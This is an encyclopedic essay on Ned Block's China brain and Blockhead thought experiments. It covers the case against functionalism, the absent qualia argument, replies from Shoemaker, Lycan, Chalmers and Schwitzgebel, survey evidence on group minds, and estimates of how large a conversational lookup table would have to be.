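# Ned Block's China Brain and Blockhead Arguments

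## The 1978 argument: a billion people running one human mind

The China brain and Blockhead are thought experiments by the American philosopher Ned Block. In the China brain, published in 1978, a billion people with radios carry out the functional organization of one human mind for an hour, and Block doubts that the whole they form feels anything. Blockhead, from 1981, is a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a stored list, and Block says it has no intelligence. Both have since been cited in disputes over whether large language models think or are conscious. The China brain is an argument against functionalism, a theory that philosophers developed partly to repair an older one, behaviorism.

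### From behaviorism to functionalism

Behaviorism is the view that having a mental state is being disposed or able to behave in certain ways. For a behaviorist, wanting an ice-cream cone is roughly being ready to reach for one when it is offered. Block reviews the standard objections in *What Is Functionalism?* (2007, first published in 1980). A person who wants the cone will reach for it only if he knows that it is a cone and not a tube of axle grease, and does not care more about losing weight. These conditions mention other mental states, which behaviorists had promised not to do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added another objection by imagining a community of perfect actors, who feel pain but have all the behavioral dispositions of people who feel none.

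Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states make it the state it is. For instance, tissue damage tends to cause pain, which tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and efforts to get away from the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Functionalism* (2004) identifies a mental state by the role it plays in its system, not by its internal constitution. Functionalists therefore treat mental states as real causes inside the system, whereas behaviorists such as Gilbert Ryle treated them only as facts about what a person would do.

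Block explains the idea with a vending machine in *Troubles with Functionalism*, the 1978 paper that contains the China brain and that he later revised. The machine sells Coke for ten cents, takes nickels and dimes, and has two internal states. Its machine table, a list saying for each state and input what the system outputs and which state it enters next, has four squares:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
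|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

In S1 the machine is waiting for ten cents, and in S2 for five more. The table gives no other information about S1 and S2. They could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit, and Block points out that the machine's parts could even be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. Philosophers call the physical mechanism that fills a causal role in a particular system its realizer, and one table can have many realizers. Nobody thinks that a Coke machine wants a dime, but according to machine functionalism, the simplest version of functionalism, some vastly larger table describes each creature with a mind, and each of the creature's mental states is one of the states in that table.

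Functionalists used this variety of realizers to argue against physicalism, which Block defines as the view that each type of mental state, such as pain, is a type of physical state. If pain is a brain state, a creature without a brain cannot be in pain, however closely its organization matches ours. Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them. Functionalists find chauvinism in physicalism and liberalism in behaviorism. In 1978, Block argued that functionalism cannot avoid both faults.

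They also disagree about where the causal roles come from. The usual method, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to write down a psychological theory, replace every mental word in it with a variable, and keep the words for inputs and outputs. Block's toy theory holds that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. The resulting definition is:

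*x* is in pain if and only if there are states F1 and F2 such that skin damage causes F1, F1 causes both "ouch" and F2, F2 causes brow wrinkling, and *x* is in F1.

The definition no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry". Block observes that it would be easy to build a gadget with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that meets the definition but feels nothing. Functionalists are betting that, with some much richer theory, anything that meets the definition will also feel pain.

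Common-sense functionalists take that theory from everyday beliefs about the mind (Block calls their view "Functionalism", with a capital F). Psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology, so they can include mechanisms unknown to laypeople. They can also count nerve signals as inputs and outputs, while common-sense functionalists are limited to things like light on the eyes and arm movements. The China brain damages one of these views more than the other.

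### Little men, then a billion people

Block begins with a robot that looks like a human body, say yours, from the outside. Its head contains a hollow cavity in which the nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the motor nerves. A group of little men, or homunculi, lives in the cavity. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state, and each man carries out one square of a machine table that describes you. For example, one man's only job is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on. He rarely has to act, and the job takes very little intelligence. Together the men realize the same machine table as you, which makes the robot functionally equivalent to you. Block credits the basic idea to Putnam.

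The China version replaces the little men with citizens. Block supposes that someone converts the government of China to functionalism and persuades its officials to realize a human mind for an hour. In the original printing, in Savage's *Perception and Cognition* (1978), the officials agree because it would enhance their international prestige. Each of a billion people gets a two-way radio that connects them to other people and to an artificial body like the robot's. Satellites visible from all over the country display the state letter in place of the card. The people and satellites serve as an external brain that communicates with the body by radio.

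Block argues that the Chinese system can have your functional organization even if it runs for only an hour. A machine table consists of conditionals: if the system were in this state and received that input, it would produce this output and move to that state. A system satisfies the table at a given time if all those conditionals are true of it at that time, whichever inputs actually arrive, so it can satisfy the table for an hour or even an instant. Your functional organization determines, among other things, how you would react to a week of reading nothing but *Reader's Digest*, but the Chinese system can share that organization without ever running for a week.

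Other practical objections do little to weaken the argument. A flood of the Yangtze could wreck the simulation, but a bomb can wreck a computer, and that doesn't mean an intact computer fails to run its program. The system might also be too slow to talk with us. Block replies that we can imagine intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse photography. He adds that his argument needs only a possible system, not a practical one.

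Many retellings change an important detail, the job each citizen does. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson present what they call a slightly updated version, in which each citizen has "the job of just one neuron". In Block's own version, the citizens replace the little men, each of whom carries out one square of the machine table. The original printing may have encouraged the confusion, because in it Block defends the figure of a billion by saying that the brain has only about a billion neurons (it has many more).

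The change matters because Block is much less sure of the neuron version, which is the one in wide circulation. He treats it separately, in note 9 of the revised paper, where he imagines a billion little men who each simulate one of your neurons and says that intuition "seems to founder" on the case. Such a device would share your psychological mechanisms and, at a very abstract level, your neurological ones too, whereas a system that works through a table square by square need not process information in anything like the way you do.

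### The absent qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels. Block half-jokingly declines to define them and borrows Louis Armstrong's reply to people who asked what jazz is: if you have to ask, you will never know. Absent qualia are what a system would have, or rather lack, if it shared our functional organization and felt nothing. The argument runs as follows, for machine functionalism:

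1. Machine functionalists identify every mental state with a state in a machine table. Some felt state Q, say a particular kind of pain, is therefore the same state as some table state S.
2. If Q and S are the same state, nothing can be in S without being in Q.
3. The system with little men or citizens for a brain can be in S, because it realizes your table.
4. There is prima facie doubt (doubt at first sight, which further argument might remove) that there is anything it is like to be this system, and hence doubt that it is ever in Q.
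5. So there is prima facie doubt that Q is S, and with it doubt that machine functionalism is true.

For step 2, Block relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's principle, in Savage's volume, that true identities hold necessarily. If pain is a table state, no possible system has one without the other, so a single possible exception would refute the identity. Block also argues there that more elaborate versions of functionalism face the same objection, since little men could realize those too.

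The argument depends mainly on step 4, and Block considers an odd challenge to it. If X-rays showed that his own head contained thousands of trained fleas, each working one square of his table, would he doubt his own pains? He replies that, since he has qualia, the challenger is asking him to suppose that a flea-head has them, which is exactly what he doubts. It is like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The reply fairly answers this objection but leaves open whether Block's doubt is justified.

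### Why Block does not stop at intuition

Block calls appeals to intuition of this sort "notoriously fallible". People once found it obvious that the earth stands still. Worse, no physical mechanism intuitively seems capable of having qualia, and a brain seems no more capable than a crowd of little men. If strangeness were the only evidence, we should also doubt that brains feel anything.

Block treats brains differently because we know that we have both brains and qualia. This gives us overwhelming reason to dismiss the doubt about whether brains have qualia, even though nobody can explain how brains produce them. We have no such knowledge about the Chinese system. Block accepts that this makes his argument partly empirical and sees no harm in it. But the point only removes a doubt about us, and adds no evidence that the Chinese system lacks qualia.

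When another person screams and winces, pain is usually the best explanation. The Chinese system's artificial body would scream and wince too, but a better explanation is that its builders designed it to mimic us, whereas nobody designed us to mimic anything. Block calls it "just crude behaviorism" to insist that such subtle behavior must still be good evidence of feeling. In the original printing, he supports this charge with an early sketch of his 1981 lookup machine. Again, he rebuts an argument that the system has qualia but doesn't argue that it lacks them.

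A science-fiction case gives more positive support. Putnam had proposed in 1967 that nothing can feel pain if its parts are themselves organized like things that feel pain, a rule meant to exclude swarms of bees. Block asks us to imagine people far smaller than an electron, who fly spaceships in formations that behave like elementary particles and make up imitation carbon and oxygen. You settle among them without knowing this, breathe the air and eat the crops. After a few years your body consists mostly of their ships. Block thinks, plausibly, that you would feel pain just as before. So having parts that contain minds cannot be what disqualifies the robot. The difference seems to be that the tiny pilots leave your psychology and neurology as they were, while the robot need not share either with you. Our reluctance to credit the robot with a mind would then reflect a reasonable belief that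 mental states depend on the kind of psychological or neural processing we have.

In the revised paper Block adds an explicit principle. We should not accept a doctrine if all of the following hold:

- it has an absurd conclusion that we have no independent reason to believe;
- we have no way of explaining the absurdity away, or of showing it to be misleading or irrelevant;
- we have no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place.

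Block thinks common-sense functionalism fails in every respect. It rests mainly on the claim that everyday truths about the mind define each mental state by its causal role. Block grants, for the sake of argument, that we can define each mental word using the others, but it does not follow that we can get rid of mental words. Someone might define pain as the cause of worry and worry as the effect of pain, and still reject a definition of pain as merely the cause of something.

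Block is also unpersuaded by the argument that functionalism is the best available answer to the question of what mental states are. That argument works only if we have reason to think the question has the kind of answer philosophers want, and if at least one candidate is minimally adequate. He doubts both. He admits that his condition about explaining the absurdity away is vulnerable, since someone might still find such an explanation. Functionalists later answered him at length.

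### What Block concedes

The principle has a different result for psychofunctionalism. Suppose the little men reproduce your psychology as science describes it, with one fetching items from a list, another comparing them, and so on. Every psychological theory true of you is then also true of the system. Block can think of no better reason to grant the system whatever mental states psychology deals with. If remembering something consists in having a sentence-like record of it in storage, then the system remembers it once one of the men has stored that record. The same holds for beliefs and desires.

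It remains doubtful whether a psychofunctional duplicate of you would have qualia, because Block suspects that qualia fall outside psychology. An experiment on how the intensity of a sensation varies with the loudness of a sound would give the same results for you and the duplicate, whether or not the duplicate felt anything. Block also compares identical twins, one of whom has worn color-inverting lenses since birth. By the age of 21 the two might be functionally equivalent, although grass looks to one the way fire hydrants look to the other. It is very hard to construct a similar case for beliefs, in which two people differ only in what they believe and no possible circumstance would reveal the difference in their behavior. Block tentatively suggests that qualia depend on the physiology or physical chemistry of our information processing rather than on the flow of information as such.

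One awkward consequence is that a duplicate of someone with a headache would presumably believe it has a headache. In the original printing, Block accepts that if the duplicate has beliefs, this one is false.

*Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar's introduction to a collection on Block's work, describes him as holding that the China-body system has intelligence, beliefs and desires but should count as having no experience. That is broader than the concession in the 1978 paper, which covers only a system that shares our scientific psychology. Block says he argued that the original system, taken as a simulation of our common-sense psychology alone, had no mentality at all.

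### Martians and the economy of Bolivia

Psychofunctionalists thus avoid much of the liberalism, but Block thinks they become chauvinistic as a result. In his example, we meet Martians whose minds match ours in every way that common sense recognizes. We trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals. Then psychologists from both planets compare notes and find that the two species could have come from opposite design choices. For example, one relies on a large memory where the other relies on heavy computation, and one reasons from a few axioms with many rules where the other uses many axioms and few rules. A theory that ties belief and enjoyment to human psychology implies that the Martians neither believe their own science nor enjoy our films. Block considers this as parochial as denying that creatures without brains can feel pain.

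A universal psychology, covering every creature with a mind, would solve the problem if it were possible, but Block says we cannot tell whether it is. In Savage's volume, he thinks some version of psychofunctionalism may yet avoid both faults, and says he has given only weak reason to think the view false. In the revised text, however, he calls psychofunctionalist theories of the states that psychology covers "hopelessly chauvinist".

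The dilemma returns when functionalists have to say what counts as an input or an output. A definition that mentions arms and legs excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, and one that mentions nerve impulses excludes machines. If functionalists require only inputs and outputs of some kind, then a rich sheik could take control of Bolivia's economy and arrange its finances to match his own functional organization. Any economic quantities could stand in for his inputs, outputs and internal states, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block treats it as a fixed point in the debate that Bolivia's economy could not have mental states.

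Block doubts that any physical description falls between these extremes. A badly burned patient might communicate in Morse code by thinking exciting and dull thoughts, which observers detect in the brain's electrical activity. The patient's brain would then be part of the output device. Functionalists hold that no single physical description fits every possible realizer of a mind, and the same reasoning implies that none fits every possible output device.

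Block writes of this last argument, "I do not claim that this is a conclusive argument against functionalism." He offers it to shift the burden of proof. Functionalists had challenged physicalists to describe the physical property that all creatures in pain share, and Block challenges functionalists to describe the inputs and outputs that all minds share. His verdict on the little men varies. In the original printing, he describes the case as not overwhelmingly powerful but sufficient to put the burden of proof on common-sense functionalists, yet in the summary he declares their view false, on the assumption that mental states belong to psychology or physiology. In the revised summary, he says only that common-sense functionalism has a bizarre consequence and that its defenders need to give us a reason to believe it.

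## How functionalists replied, from 1975 to the 2010s

Functionalists could answer Block by showing that a system with our functional organization must have qualia after all, or by explaining away the impression that it lacks them. Putnam's simpler defense, which predates Block's paper, was to exclude such systems by definition.

### Putnam's rule about parts

Under Putnam's 1967 rule, nothing can feel pain if its parts are themselves organized like things that feel pain. Block calls such a rule ad hoc, and in *Troubles with Functionalism* he tries several ways of making it precise. If it excludes only things made up entirely of such parts, it fails to exclude the robot, whose mechanical body isn't sentient. If it excludes anything with even one such part, then pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. The most promising version excludes a system only when its sentient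 parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its functional organization. Block's space colonist, whose body comes to consist of tiny pilots and their ships, is a counterexample to that version. But the example also helps functionalists, because Block can't then object to the China brain merely for having people as parts.

### Shoemaker on how we know our own qualia

In "Functionalism and Qualia" (1975), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that absent qualia are impossible, meaning that no state without feeling could have all the causes and effects of pain. He held that we know our pains feel like something because the feeling helps to cause our belief that we are in pain. If a state without feeling could have all the same causes and effects, including that belief, the feeling would make no difference to what anyone believes, and we could not know that our own pains feel like anything.

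Block replied in "Are Absent Qualia Impossible?" (1980) that a feeling can make a difference in us even if something else does the same job in another system. Brake fluid helps stop one car even though another uses a cable instead. Similarly, the feeling of pain could cause your belief that you are in pain, while a state without feeling causes the same belief in your duplicate.

This reply seems correct, but it raises a problem about your own certainty. The duplicate is as sure of its pain as you are of yours, and would defend its belief in the same words. If its belief is false, your certainty needs some support that the duplicate lacks, and functional organization can't provide it. Block writes "I cannot make up my mind" about a closely related question, whether introspection would assure him of his qualia even if his head turned out to be full of trained fleas.

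In his 1981 rejoinder, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker kept to his conclusion and said that the dispute went far beyond whether one argument succeeded, to the question of what qualia are. He had found an uncomfortable consequence of saying that absent qualia are possible, but he had not proved that they are impossible.

### Lycan on looking too closely

William Lycan (1981), in *Form, Function and Feel*, blamed the intuition on our vantage point. Someone watching the little men press buttons is too close to see the system they make up. If you were small enough to stand among the molecules of a brain, you wouldn't see anything that looked like a feeling either.

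Block answered with a variant in which one homunculus does all the work. The variant has no crowd to distract us from the whole, but it still seems doubtful that the system feels anything. This is good evidence that the number of homunculi doesn't produce the doubt. The variant is less effective against Lycan's main point, because we are still picturing a worker carrying out instructions.

Toni Adleberg's *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (2013) offers a psychological explanation that applies to both versions. It uses a model from Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols, on which people are inclined to think something is conscious only if they see it as an agent. They see it as an agent in response to simple cues such as eyes, motion and behavior with no obvious physical cause. Block tells his readers at the outset how each part makes the next one move, so they never see an agent. Adleberg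 compares this to a finding that people judge others more harshly when the room smells bad. In both cases, an irrelevant factor affects the judgment, so we should trust the judgment less.

Block's principle allows this kind of reply, because under it we should reject an absurd conclusion only if we can't explain the absurdity away. But Adleberg's explanation doesn't answer everything Block says. A mechanistic description can also contain relevant information, for instance that builders designed the system to imitate us. And if we discard the intuition that the China brain feels nothing, we still have no reason to think it feels something.

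### How many people would it take?

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people are far too few. Erdinç Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A machine table needs a square for every possible input in every state, and one can reach a number of this size by counting the inputs to a single eye. An eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and if each is either on or off, they can form 2^100,000,000 patterns, or about 10^30,000,000.

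Block's argument needs only a possible system, so it doesn't matter that no such crowd could actually exist. But the objection also challenges the intuition, because nobody can picture 10^30,000,000 people, and it is unclear why anyone should trust an impression of what the crowd as a whole would or wouldn't feel.

Sayan replies that the Churchlands wrongly assume that every combination of input and state needs its own homunculus, and he proposes a way to simulate a mind with far fewer. This could work the way long multiplication does. A clerk who knows the method can multiply any two ten-digit numbers without a table listing all of the nearly 10^20 pairs.

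This repair changes the example, however, because Block's little men each look up one square, while a smaller workforce has to divide the task into procedures, store intermediate results and combine them. If these are the procedures our own psychology uses, Block already concedes that the system has whatever mental states psychology deals with, and doubts only its qualia. The size objection therefore seriously weakens the version with one person per square, and a version with fewer people may not support all of Block's original conclusion.

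### Chalmers on replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, thinks that appeals to intuition end in a stand-off, since a brain seems as unlikely a source of experience as a population. He defends a principle of organizational invariance: if a system is conscious, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has exactly the same kind of experiences. He defines a functional organization by its components, their possible states, and rules for how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He mostly uses neurons as the components.

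Suppose Chalmers has a silicon duplicate, Robot, that feels nothing. Chips replace his neurons one at a time, each responding to the same signals in the same way as the neuron it replaces. Neighboring chips connect directly to each other, and the process continues until no neurons are left. The functional organization stays the same throughout, and the result is a copy of Robot. Since Chalmers has experiences and Robot has none, Chalmers's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

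If experience vanishes suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, switches off a whole field of experience. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If experience fades, then someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faded experiences. Joe is at a basketball game, exclaiming about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complaining of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only something like tepid pink and murky brown, and the mildest twinge. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, which would mean that Robot is conscious.

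The same reasoning applies if homunculi, or normal-sized people with radios, replace the neurons. Chalmers also lets the homunculi take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one of them does everything. He concludes that this system would still have experiences, although the homunculus would not share them.

A second argument, about "dancing" qualia, also covers duplicates whose experiences differ from ours. Suppose the duplicate sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If we divide the replacement into ten stages, some neighboring pair must differ noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. Suppose we also install the silicon circuit that distinguishes that pair in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip would change how he sees the apple on his desk, from red to blue or back again.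 He would never notice, even while staring at it, because his functional organization would be the same as if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than the story of Joe.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which you realize that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies convincingly that the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, so nothing in the system could correspond to the new belief or wish.

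Denying that Joe must be right about his experience is more promising. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection could miss a real change in such a case, and that this would not be absurd. The chips guarantee that Joe will report bright red whatever he experiences, so his report is weak evidence of what he experiences. Anyone who already distrusts Robot's reports has little reason to trust Joe's, since the same organization produces both. Chalmers points out that people who make errors on this scale, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, have impaired reasoning, and Joe does not. But none of those people had chips in place of neurons, and Joe's case may be too unusual for the comparison to show much about him.

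Chalmers also warns that if qualia depend on the material, our own may be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. Block could answer with his example of the colonist, whose matter changes while the electrochemical workings of the synapses stay the same. Someone who thinks qualia depend on those workings can say that ordinary molecular turnover preserves them, while replacing neurons with silicon does not. This position is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the electrochemistry should matter.

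Even if both arguments succeed, they establish less against Block than they may seem to. Chalmers's replacements preserve the organization of the neurons, so they support consciousness in a crowd that imitates neurons, the version Block was least confident about. They don't obviously support it in a crowd that works through a machine table, because there may be no series of small replacements that leads from a brain to a state letter and a billion lookup tasks.

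Chalmers claims only that absent qualia are impossible under the actual laws of nature. He accepts that they may be logically possible, and says that their logical possibility would be enough to refute the view that qualia are identical to functional properties, which was Block's original target. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is also consistent with there being no conscious systems without neurons, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from realizing the required organization.

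### Do other people share the intuition?

Common-sense functionalists define mental states by the causal roles that everyday beliefs assign to them, so what ordinary people think matters to their view. *The analytic functionalists were probably right*, a post on the Brains blog, treats that view as an empirical claim that people conceive of mental states in terms of functional roles. Block's example is evidence against this claim only if his reaction to it is widespread.

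Kevin Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reviews the survey evidence. In a 2008 study, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about a company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"):

| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product | 6.3 |
| It regrets its recent decision | 6.1 |
| It experiences great joy | 3.7 |
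| It feels regret | 2.8 |

People seemed willing to attribute intentions but not feelings to a group, which is close to Block's division between beliefs and qualia. Later work cast some doubt on this result. Adam Arico (2010) compared sentences about McDonald's and a man called Donald, with and without the word "feeling" and with and without a context such as "about the court's ruling". Adding context substantially affected the ratings, while adding "feeling" had no effect. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) found signs that people who attribute mental states to a company may really be thinking of its members.

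Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian took up Block's example in "What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?" (2010). According to Reuter, they used a design similar to Knobe and Prinz's, replicated their result, and found significant differences between cultures. They infer that the intuition that groups don't have experiences is to some extent culturally specific. In passages reproduced in Soyo_Kim's reading notes (2025), they cite Kashima and colleagues, who found East Asian participants far more willing than Western ones to attribute agency to groups. Huebner and his coauthors acknowledge that people's readiness to attribute mental states to something doesn't show that it has them.

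These studies offer only indirect evidence about the China brain. Sytsma and Machery object that groups differ from individuals in function and behavior as well as in what they are made of. Acme Corporation doesn't wince or scream, and nobody has organized its staff to function like a human mind. Someone could find "Acme feels regret" odd for those reasons alone and still accept that the China brain feels pain.

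### Accepting group minds

Some philosophers are willing to accept a conclusion like the one Block considers absurd. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should probably accept that the United States has a stream of experience beyond the experiences of its people. His conclusion goes further than the China brain, since nobody has organized the United States to duplicate a human mind.

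Schwitzgebel first introduces two imaginary species, which he describes at length in his 2014 manuscript. Sirian supersquids have brains spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which stay in contact by light signals while they roam the sea. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects where we have neurons. The antheads think roughly ten times more slowly than we do, but they appreciate Shakespeare, marry and hold political office. Schwitzgebel expects materialists to agree that both species are conscious, since denying it would be chauvinism in favor of life on Earth.

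The antheads are a harder case for Block than his own robot. He explains the robot's screams by saying that its builders designed it to mimic us, but he can't explain the antheads' behavior that way, because they evolved and don't mimic anyone. He could still doubt that they have qualia because their physiology differs so much from ours. But he would then have to doubt that any sufficiently different alien has qualia, and he thinks it parochial to deny that his Martians have beliefs or enjoy our films.

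Schwitzgebel then argues that a conscious being need not be very clever, since rabbits are probably conscious, and that the United States does the sorts of things materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious. One of these is processing a great deal of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, for a total of 10^14 connections. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people with 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye, and if only one three-hundredth of that visual stimulation counts as exchange between people, the total is again 10^14. The country also pursues goals and monitors itself. For example, its army goes around mountains, and its Census Bureau counts its people. The numerical comparison is loose, since a cell receiving light from a television is not much like a synapse, but Schwitzgebel relies more on the country's coordination than on the quantity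 of information it processes.

Chalmers suggested an objection to Schwitzgebel in correspondence, without endorsing it. The abilities of the United States may come mostly from those of its individual citizens, and only to a small extent from how they interact. The same would be true of an anthead controlled by two intelligent people talking inside its hump. If this is the right reason to deny that the United States is conscious, it doesn't apply to the China brain, where each person does a trivial job and the abilities come mostly from how the people are organized. One could therefore accept the supposedly absurd conclusion that the China brain is conscious and still deny that the United States is.

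Others have revived rules like Putnam's. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that when one information-integrating system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that one extra mail-in ballot in a sufficiently complicated election could then make every voter unconscious without changing how they behave. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), Christian List uses Tononi's theory to argue tentatively that groups such as corporations and states have no experiences.

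François Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule, which denies consciousness to a group if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that it isn't clear that the rule excludes actual groups. Such a narrow rule may avoid Block's colonist counterexample, but its defenders still need a reason, other than the wish to exclude group minds, to think that this relation prevents experience.

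## The 1981 argument: a machine that looks up every reply

Block had called it crude behaviorism to insist that the China brain must feel something because it acts as we do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues that behavior isn't enough for intelligence either. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, not what makes one person cleverer than another. His argument, which doesn't depend on qualia, uses the example of a machine that could keep up any conversation for an hour without thinking.

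### From the Turing test to a definition

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In Block's description, a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed period, say an hour, with a machine and a person in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

Some people took the Turing test as a definition of intelligence, and Block improves that definition before attacking it. If intelligence is defined as passing the test, the test can never be wrong, yet a machine might pass by luck or fail for an irrelevant reason. A behaviorist can instead define intelligence as a disposition to pass. This still relies too much on the judges, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychiatrist in about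 two hundred lines of code, mainly by spotting words such as "father" and responding with a prepared question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

Block therefore drops the judges. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviorists can define a "sensible" series of replies without circularity, though he doubts that they can and calls granting it an enormous concession. He then replaces "disposition" with "capacity". On the resulting definition, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

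To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of conditionals of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". A capacity adds an internal condition, as in "given this input and this internal state, the system produces that output". Paralyzed people have no disposition to answer questions, but they have the capacity, because they would answer if their nerves worked. Someone who perfectly feigns stupidity also has the capacity and would use it if he had different motives. The older point about the ice-cream cone no longer applies either, because a person's other beliefs and desires affect only whether he uses the capacity.

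Perfect actors can also pretend to be in pain when they are not, so pain behavior is not sufficient for pain. It is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent, but Block's machine is meant to do so.

### How the machine works

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, and record the list on tape. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

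Suppose the interrogator types "Do you have any pets?" The machine finds every conversation on the tape that begins with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "A parrot, but he's very rude." The interrogator asks, "What does he say?" The machine looks for conversations that begin with exactly those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, "Nothing I could repeat to my nephew." When the interrogator asks, "Then why keep him?", the machine matches all five sentences and types the sixth, "He was my sister's." The replies fit together, but the machine never worked out that "he" is the parrot, because a programmer had already done so when writing the conversation.

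Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark that could come next, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far. The tree avoids much duplication, but it doesn't make the machine any more intelligent.

Both machines have the capacity the definition requires, yet Block says each "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the definition is false and that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view called psychologism. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible circumstance even though only one thinks.

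The example also works without typing. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs, like a camera that takes pictures made of black and white dots. Programmers could then list a response to every possible sequence of inputs and install the list in a robot. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a list covering 150 years of one person's possible inputs.

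They call the result Blockhead. Block did not use the nickname in 1981, and it is unclear who coined it. Jackson called it traditional in 1993, and Block refers students to the textbook for it in an assignment for his course *Minds and Machines*. The basic idea is older than Block's paper. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy suggested that a machine with a stored response to every input would satisfy Turing's definition without matching our usual idea of thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber quotes the passage in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

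### What is wrong with the machine

Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. A man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Once we learn this, we no longer take his play as evidence of his intelligence. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for behavior that misleads us about what produced it.

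Block thinks intelligent people could build an intelligent machine. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own and not our parents'. But when the lookup machine makes a pun, it repeats one that a programmer thought of for that exact point in the conversation.

In note 16 Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Nobody would then have thought of the pun, so the machine's lack of intelligence must come from its processing, which is "of the most elementary sort". Psychologism does not require every thinker to process information as we do, so Block can still accept his Martians as intelligent. It requires only that at least one way of producing sensible behavior not count as intelligent.

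Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, which one can do without having a better definition. This reply is fair as long as it is as obvious that the machine is not intelligent as it is that paper clips are not alive, and most readers seem to think it is.

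### How large the table would be

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, as he says, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, only some of which are sensible conversations.

The tree is much smaller, because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator makes 50 of the 100 remarks, the tree has (10^15)^50, or 10^750, branches. But even if each of the universe's 10^80 or so particles could store a whole reply, the machine could store replies only through the fifth remark, which would take about 10^75 particles, because the sixth would take 10^90.

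If anything, these numbers are too low, since the definition requires a sensible response to any remark, including nonsense. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allows remarks of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and estimates that there are over 10^367 of them. No table could hold a reply to every possible opening remark. The table would also have to store how long to wait before each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

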